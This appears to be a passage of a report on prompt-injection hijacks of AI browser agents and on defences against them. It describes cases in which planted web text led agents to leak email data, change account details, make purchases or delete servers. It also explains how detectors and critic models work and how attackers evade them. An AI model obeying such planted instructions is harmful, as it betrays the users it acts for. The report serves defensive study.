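Attackers can also hijack a product whose developer has published test results. When Anthropic launched Claude for Chrome in August 2025, it reported results for 123 test cases covering 29 attack scenarios. PPC Land gives the attack success rates as 23.6% without safeguards and 11.2% with them. Careful readers could see that about one attack in nine still worked, and Zenity's later success was consistent with that. But the tests measured whether hostile content could manipulate the model, so they could not have revealed ClaudeBleed.

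The published risk does not seem to have deterred many people. The Cloud Security Alliance counts three million users exposed to ShadowPrompt, the flaw that let any website send commands to Claude's extension. The certification company AI CERTs cites Chrome Web Store data showing about seven million users by the time of ClaudeBleed. Anthropic's figures may have led some of them to keep Claude away from their bank and email accounts, which can't be seen from an installation count. A company's IT department is more likely to read such figures and act on them for all its staff.

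Publishing flaws doesn't stop developers from making similar mistakes. Koi Security reported ShadowPrompt, a flaw in Claude's browser extension, in December 2025 and published it on 26 March 2026, according to AI CERTs. The extension trusted every address under claude.ai, including one that hosted another company's outdated CAPTCHA, a test that tells people from bots. A month after publication, LayerX reported ClaudeBleed, another case of misplaced trust in the same extension. BragJack later exploited similar mistakes in Claude's extension and in Comet.

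The pattern continued into November 2026. Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* describes how a browser extension able to control claude.ai could use a feature called Dispatch to run code on the user's computer through Claude's desktop app. It could also reach a different computer signed in to the same Claude account. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman argues that other Claude features have the same design. Anthropic already had information about this kind of flaw, because researchers had been reporting it for almost a year.

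### Does publishing weaknesses help attackers?

Publishing a flaw can help criminals, especially when users have no fix to install. Brave published its first attack on Comet believing that Perplexity had fixed the flaw, then learned that the browser was still partly exposed. For a time, anyone could read how the attack worked and try a variation. When the flaws in programming tools became public in October, Codex and Microsoft's VS Code still had no fix.

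Secrecy also has drawbacks, as a flaw in Chromium, the software behind most AI browsers, shows. Lyra Rebane reported it privately to Google in late 2022. Google's developers reportedly called it serious but had still not fixed it more than 42 months later, when the company accidentally published working attack code. Shrivastava's *Google posts Chromium browsers' proof-of-concept exploit code without a fix* cites an Ars Technica report that found no confirmed widespread abuse. Secrecy had put no pressure on Google to fix the flaw, and the accident then gave criminals the code before users had a patch.

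Secrecy also protects users less when researchers can find the same flaw independently, because a criminal may find it too. Anthropic told LayerX that someone else had already reported the issue behind ClaudeBleed, and Noma's report came a day after Forever's.

Publication can also help other developers. Sahib, in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers*, says that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's security recommendations when it released Atlas. Sahib works for Brave, so he has an interest in claiming credit. Zenity still hijacked Atlas, but if the claim is right, Atlas users benefited from a published attack on another browser.

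Researchers usually report a flaw privately, allow time for a repair and then publish. Brave withheld details of a flaw in Opera Neon at Opera's request and released them later. This works fairly well for ordinary bugs, because the researcher can wait for the patch, but prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Researchers can warn users about this kind of flaw without publishing the attack's exact wording. A Comet user can decide to lock a password vault, or block the agent's access to it, without seeing the text of the malicious calendar invitation.

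Publishing details can also help researchers and criminals equally. In the invented example, suppose that publishing more about a product halves the average time each group needs to find a flaw, to three months for researchers and 12 months for criminals. Criminals still find it first in 20% of cases. If the repair takes two days, the total chance that criminals find the flaw before the developer repairs it remains about 20%, but if the repair takes seven months, that chance rises from 40% to 55%. Publishing is therefore much safer for users when the developer repairs flaws quickly.

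### The European duty to report exploited flaws

The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, requires manufacturers to report some vulnerabilities to the authorities. As adopted in 2024, the reporting duty applies from 11 September 2026 and most of the other requirements from 11 December 2027. The reporting duty also covers products already on the market.

A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that someone is actively exploiting a vulnerability in its product. It must send a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report no later than 14 days after a fix or other remedy becomes available. It sends all three to a national computer security team and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and must also inform the affected users.

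The Act counts a vulnerability as actively exploited only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has used it in a system without the owner's permission. Researchers' attacks on their own accounts don't count. Even if the duty had applied since 2025, the published evidence on the flaws in the table would not have triggered it.

The Act lists standalone and embedded browsers among its "important" products, along with password managers, but has no separate category for AI agents. Comet and Opera Neon clearly fall under it as browsers, and an extension such as Claude in Chrome appears to qualify as software sold or supplied in its own right. It is less certain whether the Act covers an agent that people use only through a website, because it covers processing on a company's servers mainly when a product needs that processing to work.

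It also matters whether prompt injection counts as a vulnerability. The Act's definition includes any weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, which seems broad enough to cover prompt injection, but a developer that regards the agent's behaviour as intended might disagree.

The duty begins only after the harm Staufer warns about has occurred and the manufacturer knows of it. A bank that refunds a hijacked purchase as card fraud may never tell the agent's developer, who then has nothing to report. From December 2027, manufacturers will also have to test their products regularly, have a policy for handling vulnerability reports and publish information about the flaws they have fixed. The Act doesn't require them to publish how often attacks on their agents succeed.

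## Which protections limit what a hijacked agent can do?

Developers use model training and detectors to try to prevent hijacks. Separate browsers, site lists, confirmation steps and spending limits reduce the damage when a hijack succeeds. Researchers have also proposed agents whose software either keeps hostile text from the model that chooses the actions or restricts what that model can do after it receives such text.

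### Training and detectors

Developers train a model against prompt injection by collecting tasks in which a page or document contains a planted instruction, then adjusting the model until it carries on with the user's task. This makes attacks succeed less often but doesn't guarantee that they will fail. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which adaptive attackers defeated trained models even though they could see only the models' outputs.

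A detector is a separate program that checks a page before the agent acts on it. SnapGuard, which Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, built for agents that work from screenshots, does this in three steps:

1. It measures how much the sharpness of edges varies across the screenshot. Ordinary pages mix fine detail with plain areas, while the hostile images in the researchers' data were often more uniform. A score below 4,450 counts as suspicious.
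2. It inverts the near-white areas, which can make faint text readable, and extracts the text from both versions of the image.
3. It searches that text for wording that asks the agent to click something, open a link, enter a password or override its instructions.

SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 9% of harmless images. Results varied widely by type of attack. SnapGuard caught 75% of product pictures that an attacker had subtly altered when given the picture alone, but only 13% when given a screenshot of the page. It also wrongly flagged 14% of harmless screenshots, close to GPT-6 Astra's false alarm rate on the BrowseSafe++ pages.

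A slower detector does not necessarily catch more attacks. GPT-4o, prompted to look for attacks, caught 55% and flagged no harmless images, but it took 14.5 seconds per image, compared with 1.8 for SnapGuard. Du and colleagues also showed that SnapGuard still works when images contain random noise, but an attacker who knew how it worked could avoid the wording it searches for.

Wang and colleagues tested five other detectors on imitation social media posts, code-sharing pages and forms, and none kept both missed attacks and false alarms low. BrowseSafe, the detector from Perplexity and Purdue, missed 41% to 64% of hostile pages, depending on the page type. WebSentinel missed at most 1% but wrongly flagged up to 44% of clean pages.

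These defences are still worth having, especially together. Suppose a detector catches 66% of attacks and the model follows 1% of those that get through. If the two fail independently, about one attack in 300 succeeds. But an attacker who can test attacks on the finished product will keep only the wording that gets past both, so the real rate may be much higher.

### A browser without the user's accounts

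A more reliable way to limit the damage is to give the agent a browser that isn't logged in to anything:

1. The agent starts with its own browser profile, a separate set of cookies, saved passwords and history, which contains no logins.
2. A hostile page directs the agent to the user's bank.
3. The browser has no cookie for the bank, so the bank returns its login page. The agent can go no further unless it also has the password.

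Denying the agent access to the user's accounts works however persuasive the hostile text is. It doesn't protect anything the user has typed into the chat, and the agent can still bring back false information. It also rules out many of the tasks people want an agent for. An agent without access to the shop account can find dishwasher tablets but can't reorder them from the user's past purchases.

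A middle option is to give the agent a browser profile that is signed in to only one account. If Maria's agent had been signed in only to the shop, the attacker could still have taken her address from the shop account and changed the account's email address, but could not have read her email or deleted the shop's warning.

Zenity's Agent127 attack reached programs on the user's own machine. An agent normally can't open those programs if its browser runs on the developer's computers instead.

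### Limits on which sites the agent can use

An allowlist is a list of websites that the agent may open. If the user asks for printer ink and the list contains only the shop, a product review may contain an instruction to open the user's mailbox, but the software will refuse to load it even if the model decides to follow the instruction. The software has to check both the address the agent requests and the address where the request ends up, because a page can redirect the agent to another site. In the Trail of Bits audit, Comet opened a page that redirected it to Gmail.

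The list of permitted sites doesn't block harmful actions on those sites. The hijacked agent could still buy the wrong ink or change the delivery address. Someone also has to write the list, and the right sites for an open-ended request, such as finding a cheap hotel, aren't known in advance.

Google's security design for Chrome's agent, published in December 2025, uses "Agent Origin Sets" to restrict the agent during each task to sites relevant to the user's request. TechBriefly's *Google uses Gemini critic model to monitor Chrome agents* (2025) explains that the sets distinguish between origins the agent may only read and those where it may also act. An agent comparing prices could, for instance, read product listings at several shops but click and type at only one.

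Google combines these limits with a second Gemini model, the User Alignment Critic. The process works as follows:

1. The planning model reads the page and proposes an action.
2. The critic receives a description of that action but not the page itself.
3. The critic compares the action with the user's goal and vetoes it if the two don't match.
4. The planning model tries again. After repeated failures, according to 9to5Google, control returns to the user.

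If the user asked for printer ink and the planning model proposes a bank transfer, the critic should veto it. Because the critic never reads the page, instructions in a hostile review can't reach it directly. But the critic may approve an order for ink from a dishonest seller, because the order matches the user's goal and the critic can't see the page that would reveal the fraud. The critic is also a language model and can make mistakes.

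Google describes its design as layered, combining fixed rules with defences that work only some of the time. It aims to make attacks difficult and costly, and later tests suggest it is right not to claim that it can prevent them. About two months after Google's announcement, Roesner and Kohlbrenner found that Gemini in Chrome read a frame from another site. Their test doesn't show whether the origin limits failed or didn't apply to that part of Gemini. In August 2026, Zenity presented an attack in which Gemini deleted live servers.

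### Confirmation steps and password managers

Google's design for Chrome also includes confirmation steps, such as one before a purchase, according to *Google explains how Chrome secures agentic AI features with human oversight guardrails*.

Attacks on earlier products show what a sound confirmation step needs:

1. Fixed code, not the model, decides that the action needs approval, and it covers every way of performing that action. OpenAI's block on Amazon's purchase button did not cover a chat message asking Rufus to buy the goods.
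2. The browser shows the recipient, amount and delivery address from the request it is about to send, not from the model's summary.
3. The user answers where neither the agent nor a web page can click or type. Atlas accepted text on an attacker's page as the user's approval to send messages.
4. The approval covers one action and lapses if any detail changes. LayerX found that Claude's extension did not tie approvals firmly to particular actions.

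Even then, the step protects only the actions on its list, which may not include opening a link.

A password manager that fills in the login form itself prevents the agent from copying the password to an attacker. This protection fails if the agent can open the vault like any other website, as Comet did with a user's 1Password vault before sending a password to an attacker. The user should therefore also keep the vault locked or block the agent from opening it.

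### Restoring the separation between websites

Wang and colleagues propose a version of the same-origin policy that applies to the agent itself. Their system, SOPGuard, lets the agent type data into a website only if the data came from that website. Otherwise, the agent must ask the user.

An agent might check an order at a shop and then open a Reddit thread where someone has written a comment telling it to post the customer's address.

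1. When the agent read the order, SOPGuard labelled the data with the shop's origin.
2. The agent writes a reply containing the address. SOPGuard asks the model which earlier data the reply draws on and gives the reply the same label.
3. The agent tries to type the reply into Reddit. SOPGuard compares the labels, finds that the shop and Reddit don't match, and pauses.
4. A pop-up names both sites and offers the user two buttons, Approve and Deny.

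The second step is necessary because an agent rarely copies data word for word. It may summarise an email or add up several bills, and the result still contains private information. If SOPGuard instead attached the label of every site visited so far, it would interrupt the user constantly.

The researchers added SOPGuard to BrowserOS, the open-source browser they had already attacked. In their benchmark, data no longer crossed between sites without approval in any run. Task completion showed no statistically significant change on any of four benchmarks, and tasks took 2% to 6% longer.

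The zero result is less reliable than it looks because SOPGuard uses a language model to assign some of the labels. With GPT-5.4 and OpenAI o3, predicted and correct labels overlapped by at least 95.5% on average, but GPT-5.4-mini did worse. The team also wrote attacks meant to make the model assign the wrong label. A program that kept rewriting the attack succeeded slightly more often than the original attacks, though it needed many more attempts. The benchmark counted only data written into a page, so it doesn't show whether SOPGuard would stop an agent that puts private data in a web address, as Maria's did.

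A more basic objection is that crossing between sites is a poor test of harm. An agent triggers a warning when it harmlessly copies a booking reference from an email to an airline's site, but not when it posts private account details in a public comment on the site that holds the account.

### Turning hostile text into numbers

Jacob and colleagues separate the model that reads hostile text from the model that acts. Willison proposed the basic idea in 2023. A "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but can't take actions, while a "privileged" model chooses the actions and never receives the text. In its original form, this design is too strict for shopping, because the privileged model gets no information from product reviews.

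Jacob and colleagues therefore let the quarantined model pass on answers only as whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values or choices from a fixed list. None of these can contain text written by an attacker. In their shopping agent, the quarantined model gives each review two scores from 0 to 10, one for how strongly it supports the product and one for how relevant it is. The privileged model receives the median scores and the number of reviews. If a review orders the agent to change the delivery address, the privileged model still receives only these numbers.

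They tested this on 500 shopping requests in WebShop, a simulated shop with about 1.2 million products. For each request, they added an attack to one review of the product that fitted best, claiming that the product was a federally banned substance and ordering the agent to go back and choose something else. They counted a result only if it occurred in at least three of five trials.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, undefended | Tasks completed, defended | Attacks succeeded, undefended | Attacks succeeded, defended |
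| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shopping | GPT-4o | 21.8% | 22.4% | 31.7% | 0% |
| Scheduling meetings | GPT-4o | 90.0% | 91.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Fixing software bugs | GPT-5.2 | 68.3% | 45.0% | 98.9% | 0% |

The defence protected the shopping agent with no apparent loss in performance, but the older model failed nearly four in five tasks with or without it, so the test could easily have missed a loss. The attack also only tried to discourage a purchase, not to spend money or steal data. The design should block those attacks too if they arrive in a review. However, the privileged model still reads the rest of the product page, including the description. Sellers write the description on many marketplaces, so a dishonest seller could put the instructions there instead.

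Withholding text from an agent makes it less useful when the details matter. The bug-fixing agent fixed about a third fewer bugs when it received the type of bug and the lines of code involved but not the user's description of the problem. An agent that answers emails would have the same difficulty, because no short list of choices can represent everything a person might write.

Numbers can also be false. One fake review barely moves the median of nine genuine ones, but a seller who posts ten more fake reviews can largely determine it. Jacob and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't prevent this.

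### Tracking what influenced each action

*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) is designed to stop both false data and planted instructions while still letting agents move data between sites. It uses information-flow control, an established technique in which software records where data came from and who may see it. Several of the researchers work at Microsoft, which makes Edge and Copilot.

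In SPIDES, the user keeps a list of trusted websites and is assumed to have accounts only on those. The operators of these sites put two kinds of label on parts of their pages. The first shows whether the operator vouches for the content, so a shop would mark its own prices as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. The second lists who may read the content, which for a saved card could be only the user and the shop. SPIDES treats everything on other websites as untrusted and public.

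In the paper's example, a shop's page contains a price, a saved card and a review that orders the agent to email an outsider. SPIDES handles it as follows:

1. The agent sees the price, but placeholders replace the review and the card number.
2. The agent can ask a quarantined model to process the hidden review. The answer is also hidden from the agent.
3. If the agent needs to read the review itself, it can reveal it. SPIDES then marks the agent's whole context, meaning everything its model is working from, as untrusted for the rest of the task.
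4. If the agent then clicks "buy", SPIDES pauses and asks the user, because the review might have influenced the click.

SPIDES bases its decisions on two conditions. The first is that nothing untrusted is in the agent's context or in the text it is about to send. The second is that the receiving website may read every piece of private data involved. For example, if a form contains a card number that only the shop may read and an address that the shop and a courier may read, only the shop may receive the form.

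| Action | What SPIDES requires without the user's approval |
| --- | --- |
| Reading the current page | Nothing |
| Clicking, opening a page or submitting a form on a trusted site | The first condition |
| The same actions on any other site | Either condition |
| Typing or selecting an option without submitting | Either condition |
| Running the agent's own scripts in a page | SPIDES always blocks this |

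The either-or rule lets an agent paste a booking reference into an airline's form, because no attacker could have influenced that decision. The last row would rule out the ability Zenity exploited in Claude in Chrome.

Zverev and colleagues built 28 linked websites with 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed that the model that acts would follow any hostile instructions that reached it, so in those cases the test software replaced its next commands with the attacker's. The results therefore measure the protections around the model rather than how well each model resists attacks. The totals below combine the published results for different types of task and attack.

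| Model | Tasks completed, no defence | Tasks completed, SPIDES | Attacks succeeded, no defence | Attacks succeeded, SOPGuard | Attacks succeeded, SPIDES |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 91% | 86% | 96% | 58% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 88% | 77% | 95% | 58% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 89% | 82% | 93% | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 69% | 69% | 72% | 66% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58% | 67% | 58% | 53% | 0% |

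SPIDES lowered the task completion rate of three of the models by 5 to 11 percentage points. Opus 5.5 completed more tasks with SPIDES, because Anthropic's safety filters blocked some tasks that involved login details or phishing messages, and SPIDES hid the login details from the main model. SPIDES also roughly doubled the estimated cost of running a task, to between $0.37 and $1.42.

SOPGuard let no attacks through on its own team's benchmark but let more than half through on the SPIDES test, mostly because many of the SPIDES attacks stayed within one site or triggered harmful actions without moving data. Each design did best on the test its own team built, but the SPIDES result for SOPGuard deserves more weight because that test covers more kinds of harm.

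The team also tested UCM, an earlier design that Zverev helped write. UCM passes on numbers and fixed choices in much the same way as Jacob and colleagues' design. It blocked every planted instruction, but attacks using false data succeeded in 43% to 63% of runs. That range comes from only six scenarios, but it confirms the weakness that Jacob and colleagues acknowledge.

The 0% for SPIDES depends on correct labels. If a trusted shop forgets to label its reviews, SPIDES treats them as trusted and the agent reads them without restriction. Zverev and colleagues argue that labelling should not be a great burden because websites already provide similar information for screen readers. Vardanyan's experience with a commercial agent suggests otherwise, since even well-known form builders left buttons unlabelled. The labels for who may read data can also be too coarse because they name websites rather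 than people. SPIDES may therefore not stop an agent from sending private data to a stranger who uses the same site.

### How the designs would have handled Maria's agent

In Maria's case, a hostile review made the agent leak details from her mailbox and then change the email address on her shop account. The following table shows how each protection would affect those two steps.

| Protection | Leak from the mailbox | Change of email address | What Maria gives up |
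| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Browser with no logins | Blocked | Blocked | The agent can't place the order |
| Allowlist with only the shop | Blocked | Not blocked | Comparing prices elsewhere |
| Confirmation before account changes | Not blocked | Blocked if she refuses | A little time |
| SOPGuard | Pauses only if it also checks web addresses | Not blocked, because the new address came from the shop's own page | Time, whenever data moves between sites |
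| Review scores instead of text | Blocked | Blocked | Any detail in the reviews |
| SPIDES | Blocked if the shop labels reviews and she refuses | Blocked on the same conditions | Time, and some failed tasks |

### Capped cards and signed purchases

Payment limits reduce the loss when other protections fail. Some banks and card companies issue virtual card numbers that work only once, only at one shop, or only up to a set amount. If Maria had stored a card capped at £40, the attacker's order for a phone would have failed. An order for a £40 gift card would still have gone through, and the cap would not have protected her mailbox or her data.

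Visa and Mastercard announced payment schemes for agents in April 2025, called Visa Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard Agent Pay. Both replace the card number with a token, a substitute number that the network can restrict to a particular agent and to the user's spending rules. A thief who copies the token can't use it freely elsewhere. But a hijacked agent can still use the token issued to it, so blocking its purchases depends on the spending rules.

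Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, adds signed records called mandates. When the user is present, the process is roughly as follows:

1. The agent assembles an order, and the shop signs the items and price.
2. The user's device shows the order.
3. The user approves it, and the device signs it with a secret key.
4. The companies handling the payment can check the signature. If anyone has changed the order since then, the check fails.

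For purchases made while the user is away, the user signs an instruction in advance, such as permission to buy running shoes below a certain price before a certain date.

A valid signature proves that someone used the user's key to approve this exact order or instruction and that nobody has altered it since. It would reveal whether an attacker had swapped the goods or raised the price after approval. It doesn't prove that the user understood the order, that the goods are genuine or that the agent chose them honestly. If hidden text persuades the agent to pick a counterfeit watch and the user approves the order because the photograph looks right, the valid signature records the user's consent to the attacker's choice. A fake shop can also sign its offer, unless something else verifies who runs the shop.

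Signing in advance is riskier, because the user never sees the final order. A counterfeit at £180 satisfies an instruction to buy a watch for less than £200. Naming the shop and the exact model would help, but the user would have to do much of the shopping to choose them.

The agent must also be unable to use the signing key. If it can press the approval button in the browser, the signature doesn't prove that the user approved the payment. A fingerprint check on the user's phone would prevent this. Mandates also protect only payments that require them. When a browser agent clicks "buy now" in an ordinary shop, it pays with the saved card without a mandate.

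### When protection makes the agent less useful

Most of these protections eventually rely on a person reading a prompt, and the tests provide little evidence of how well people do that. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who refuses every request an attacker has influenced and approves all the others. Wang and colleagues don't count a transfer as a violation once the user has approved it, so their results wouldn't count careless approvals either. If a real user approved a hostile request at a prompt, SPIDES would let the attack through.

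Users are likely to approve requests carelessly when nearly all of them are harmless. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task, so someone who gives an agent five tasks a day would see about nine requests. If the agent reads 50 pages a day and hostile pages are as rare as they are in Common Crawl, they would answer about 23,000 harmless requests for each hostile page the agent read. The researchers chose tasks that test their system, so ordinary use might require fewer approvals, but even with a tenth as many, the user would get little practice at spotting a bad one.

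SOPGuard needed 0.22 approvals per completed task on the same websites, mainly because it checks for fewer kinds of harm. When Zverev and colleagues held every design to SPIDES's standard of security, UCM, which normally never asks the user, had to request approval before some actions. SPIDES generally completed the most tasks for a small number of approvals. A developer can therefore reduce interruptions by improving tracking as well as by accepting more risk.

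Fixed limits don't need the user's approval, so an allowlist that leaves out the bank's site still blocks it when the user is tired. Vardanyan concludes that developers should build specialised agents with limits written in code instead of agents that can do anything on the web. He sells a browser agent, so he has a commercial interest in how people build them, but his argument fits Zenity's tests of Atlas, in which the fixed block on the purchase button worked better than the model's judgement.

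Fixed limits reduce an agent's usefulness more for some tasks than for others. Reordering dishwasher tablets needs one shop, one saved address and perhaps £20, so a user could restrict the agent to exactly that and lose almost nothing. An agent that sorts a mailbox has to read messages from strangers alongside private ones and reply to some of them. Its developer can block purchases and new websites, but blocking incoming mail or outgoing replies would remove the reason to use the agent.

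## Who bears the loss, and can a website refuse the agent?

Whether a user gets money back after a hijack depends largely on whether the law treats the payment as authorised. Maria's case is fairly easy, because the attacker, not her agent, used her card to order the phone. The case of the tablet that Zenity had Atlas order through Rufus would be harder, because the user's own agent arranged the purchase in a session the user had let it use.

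### When a payment counts as unauthorised

In the United States, Regulation E covers debit cards, prepaid cards and electronic transfers from a consumer's bank account, while Regulation Z covers credit cards. The table, based on Chargeflow's *Agentic Commerce Regulation in 2026* (2026), compares them with the UK's Payment Services Regulations. Chargeflow sells software that helps shops contest disputed payments.

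| Rule | A payment is unauthorised when | What the customer can lose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulation E | Someone else initiates it without actual authority, and the consumer gets no benefit | $50 if reported within two business days, up to $500 after that, and no limit on later transfers if the customer misses the 60-day deadline |
| Regulation Z | Someone uses the card without actual, implied or apparent authority, and the cardholder gets no benefit | At most $50 |
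| UK regulations | The payer did not consent in the way agreed with the payment provider | Usually little or nothing, unless the payer acted fraudulently or with gross negligence |

Suppose the tablet cost $400 and the user paid by debit card. If the payment was unauthorised and the user reported it within two business days, they would lose at most $50. If it was authorised, they could lose all $400. They couldn't return the tablet either, because it went to the attacker's address.

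The user could argue that the attacker initiated the payment, had no authority to do so and kept the goods. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs*, guidance from the US consumer finance regulator, supports part of this argument. It classes a transfer as unauthorised if someone makes it with login details stolen in a data breach or obtained through fraud. In a hijack, however, the attacker deceives the agent rather than the user.

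The bank could compare the agent to a relative who borrows a card. Under the CFPB's official interpretation, if the relative spends more than the consumer allowed, the consumer is fully liable until they tell the bank that the relative may no longer use the card. The law firm Goodwin applies the same reasoning to AI in its alert *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026). It concludes that a consumer who gives an agent credentials to make payments is presumed to have authorised its transfers, even those that go beyond what the consumer intended.

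The law firm Goodwin considers it largely settled whether the user or the bank bears the loss, but others disagree. The Consumer Bankers Association (CBA), a trade body for banks, says the existing rules have "an uncertain application" to payments by agents. In *The Payment Infrastructure Layer*, the law firm FBT Gibbons identifies a gap in Regulation E that no regulator has addressed, and gives the example of an agent that buys the wrong replacement filter at double the price.

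Goodwin's reasoning works better for the filter than for a hijack, because a relative who overspends makes their own choice, while a hijacked agent carries out a stranger's. Many browser agents also never receive credentials, because the user has already logged in, though a court could decide that letting the agent use the session amounts to giving it credentials. Chargeflow found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026.

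Credit card users have a lower cap on losses but may find it harder to show that a payment was unauthorised, because the agent may have had apparent authority. This generally exists when a person's own conduct leads others to reasonably believe that someone may act for them. A shop has some reason to believe this when an order comes from the user's account, with the right cookie and a saved card.

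Banks may also have to correct some payments that customers did authorise. Regulation E counts an "incorrect" transfer as an error, and Dickinson Bradshaw's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that banks may unwittingly cover losses from agents' mistakes. This seems a weak basis for a refund after an agent is hijacked, since the bank would have transferred exactly the amount the shop requested.

### What the card networks have decided

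Card networks have their own process for disputed payments, the chargeback, in which the cardholder's bank takes the money back from the shop's bank. Visa has gone furthest in writing rules for agents. It released them on 18 April 2026, according to *Visa's Agentic Payment Rules Expose Compliance Tensions* (Witherspoon, Carroll and Perfetti, 2026).

The October 2026 edition of Visa's rules makes the cardholder responsible for any action by an "Agentic Payment Provider". TinyFish's *When the First Agent Purchase Gets Disputed* quotes the wording as "as if the cardholder initiated the transaction". Read literally, that wording would cover a purchase by a hijacked agent. But a network's rules can't take away consumers' refund rights under federal law. Chargeflow also notes that the new section adds no dispute procedure.

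The rule may not apply to most browser agents. Visa wrote it for agents that pay with a token issued through its own programme, not with a card saved on a shop's website. The cardholder's bank would probably handle a complaint about a purchase made with a saved card as an ordinary dispute.

FBT Gibbons reports that Mastercard's public transaction rules do not mention agents, despite the company's Agent Pay scheme. American Express has made the most generous commitment. According to The Paypers' *Chargebacks911 warns of dispute risk gap in agentic payments*, it has promised to cover erroneous purchases by agents registered on its network. It is unclear whether "erroneous" includes purchases caused by an attacker, and an unregistered browser agent presumably isn't covered.

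Some agents can pay in stablecoins, digital tokens designed to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. FBT Gibbons describes Coinbase's x402, a payment method for agents that settles instantly and has no chargebacks. If a hijacked agent pays this way, the user has no standard right to dispute the payment.

### The position in the UK and the EU

UK law lets another person start a payment for the payer, so a payment isn't unauthorised just because an agent made it. It is unauthorised if it fell outside the consent the customer gave, and the provider then normally bears the loss. A bank might argue that leaving an agent unattended in a logged-in account was gross negligence, but that would be harsh on a customer who used the product as advertised.

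The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation*, published on 14 July 2026, asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, and Chargeflow found no government response by 16 November.

The UK regulations grew out of an EU directive, and under EU law too, who bears the loss depends on whether the payer consented. The EU has provisionally agreed new payment rules. Separately, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026, with an article on agents that make contracts for consumers. The article would let users choose whether the agent must confirm every purchase, only some, or none. According to Chargeflow, consumers would keep their rights even if they chose no confirmation. But the article excludes financial services and leaves the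 validity of contracts to national law, so it wouldn't settle who pays after an agent is hijacked.

### Claims against the developer

A user whose bank refuses a refund might try to recover the money from the company that made the agent. Goodwin considers disputes between users and platforms the greater legal risk, because the law on them is less settled.

The developer's terms of use may limit what the user can recover. Consumer software contracts commonly exclude indirect losses and cap liability for other losses, often at around what the customer has paid, so a user of a free browser who lost $400 might recover very little under the contract. However, courts can refuse to enforce unfair terms, particularly against consumers in the UK and EU, and the user might also sue for negligence.

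Developers' descriptions of their safeguards may not help users much. Google says Gemini "aims to ask" before certain steps, but a user would struggle to enforce that as a promise. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, warned in September 2026 against using agents to shield companies from blame. Chargeflow reports that he also thought it was not the time for new laws on AI agents.

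### Amazon's case against Perplexity

The main court case about browser agents concerns whether a shop can keep them out. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products had no permission to use the Amazon store. According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, Perplexity declined to add a label that would have let Amazon recognise and block the agent. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon alleges Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser and broke an earlier agreement to pause shopping by AI agents.

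Amazon sued in November 2025 after technical blocks and a cease-and-desist letter failed. It relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against hacking, and a similar California law.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the agent out of Amazon's store while the case continued. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, she reasoned that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission and that its customers' permission was not enough. SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026) reported on 17 March that two judges of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, had suspended the order during the appeal.

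A Ninth Circuit panel heard the appeal on 11 June and vacated the injunction on 4 August. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless" (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*). The court refused on 10 September (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). The lawsuit returns to the district court, and there seems to have been no further ruling.

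### Why the court decided that the user does the accessing

The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The panel therefore had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers when Comet shopped there. The law firm Wilson Sonsini sets out the reasoning, which goes roughly like this:

1. The browser on the user's own machine requests a page from Amazon and displays it.
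2. Comet's agent takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. Perplexity's servers send back instructions, and the agent carries them out in the user's browser.
4. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's, so Perplexity itself does not enter Amazon's computers.
5. The agent can't be the one accessing them either, because "whoever" means a person and the agent is a tool, however advanced.
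6. That leaves the user, who accesses Amazon with the tool's help.

The panel drew on the technical account in the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which the digital rights group filed with Mozilla and others in support of Perplexity.

Amazon relied on an earlier case in which the Ninth Circuit held Power Ventures liable for causing messages to appear on Facebook. The panel found that case different because Power Ventures' own systems had contacted Facebook's. The panel also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in favour of the accused. Under Amazon's interpretation of the law, a shopper who let Comet into their own account might have committed a crime by helping Perplexity get in.

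The claim under California law failed for the same reason. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of harm weak, including its argument that the agent might not choose the best product or price for the customer.

McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, called the district court's decision "a shockingly poor effort" to apply the CFAA to agents. The appeals court described the software more carefully, but step 3 is open to challenge because Perplexity's servers chose each click, even though the user's machine delivered it.

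### What a website can still do

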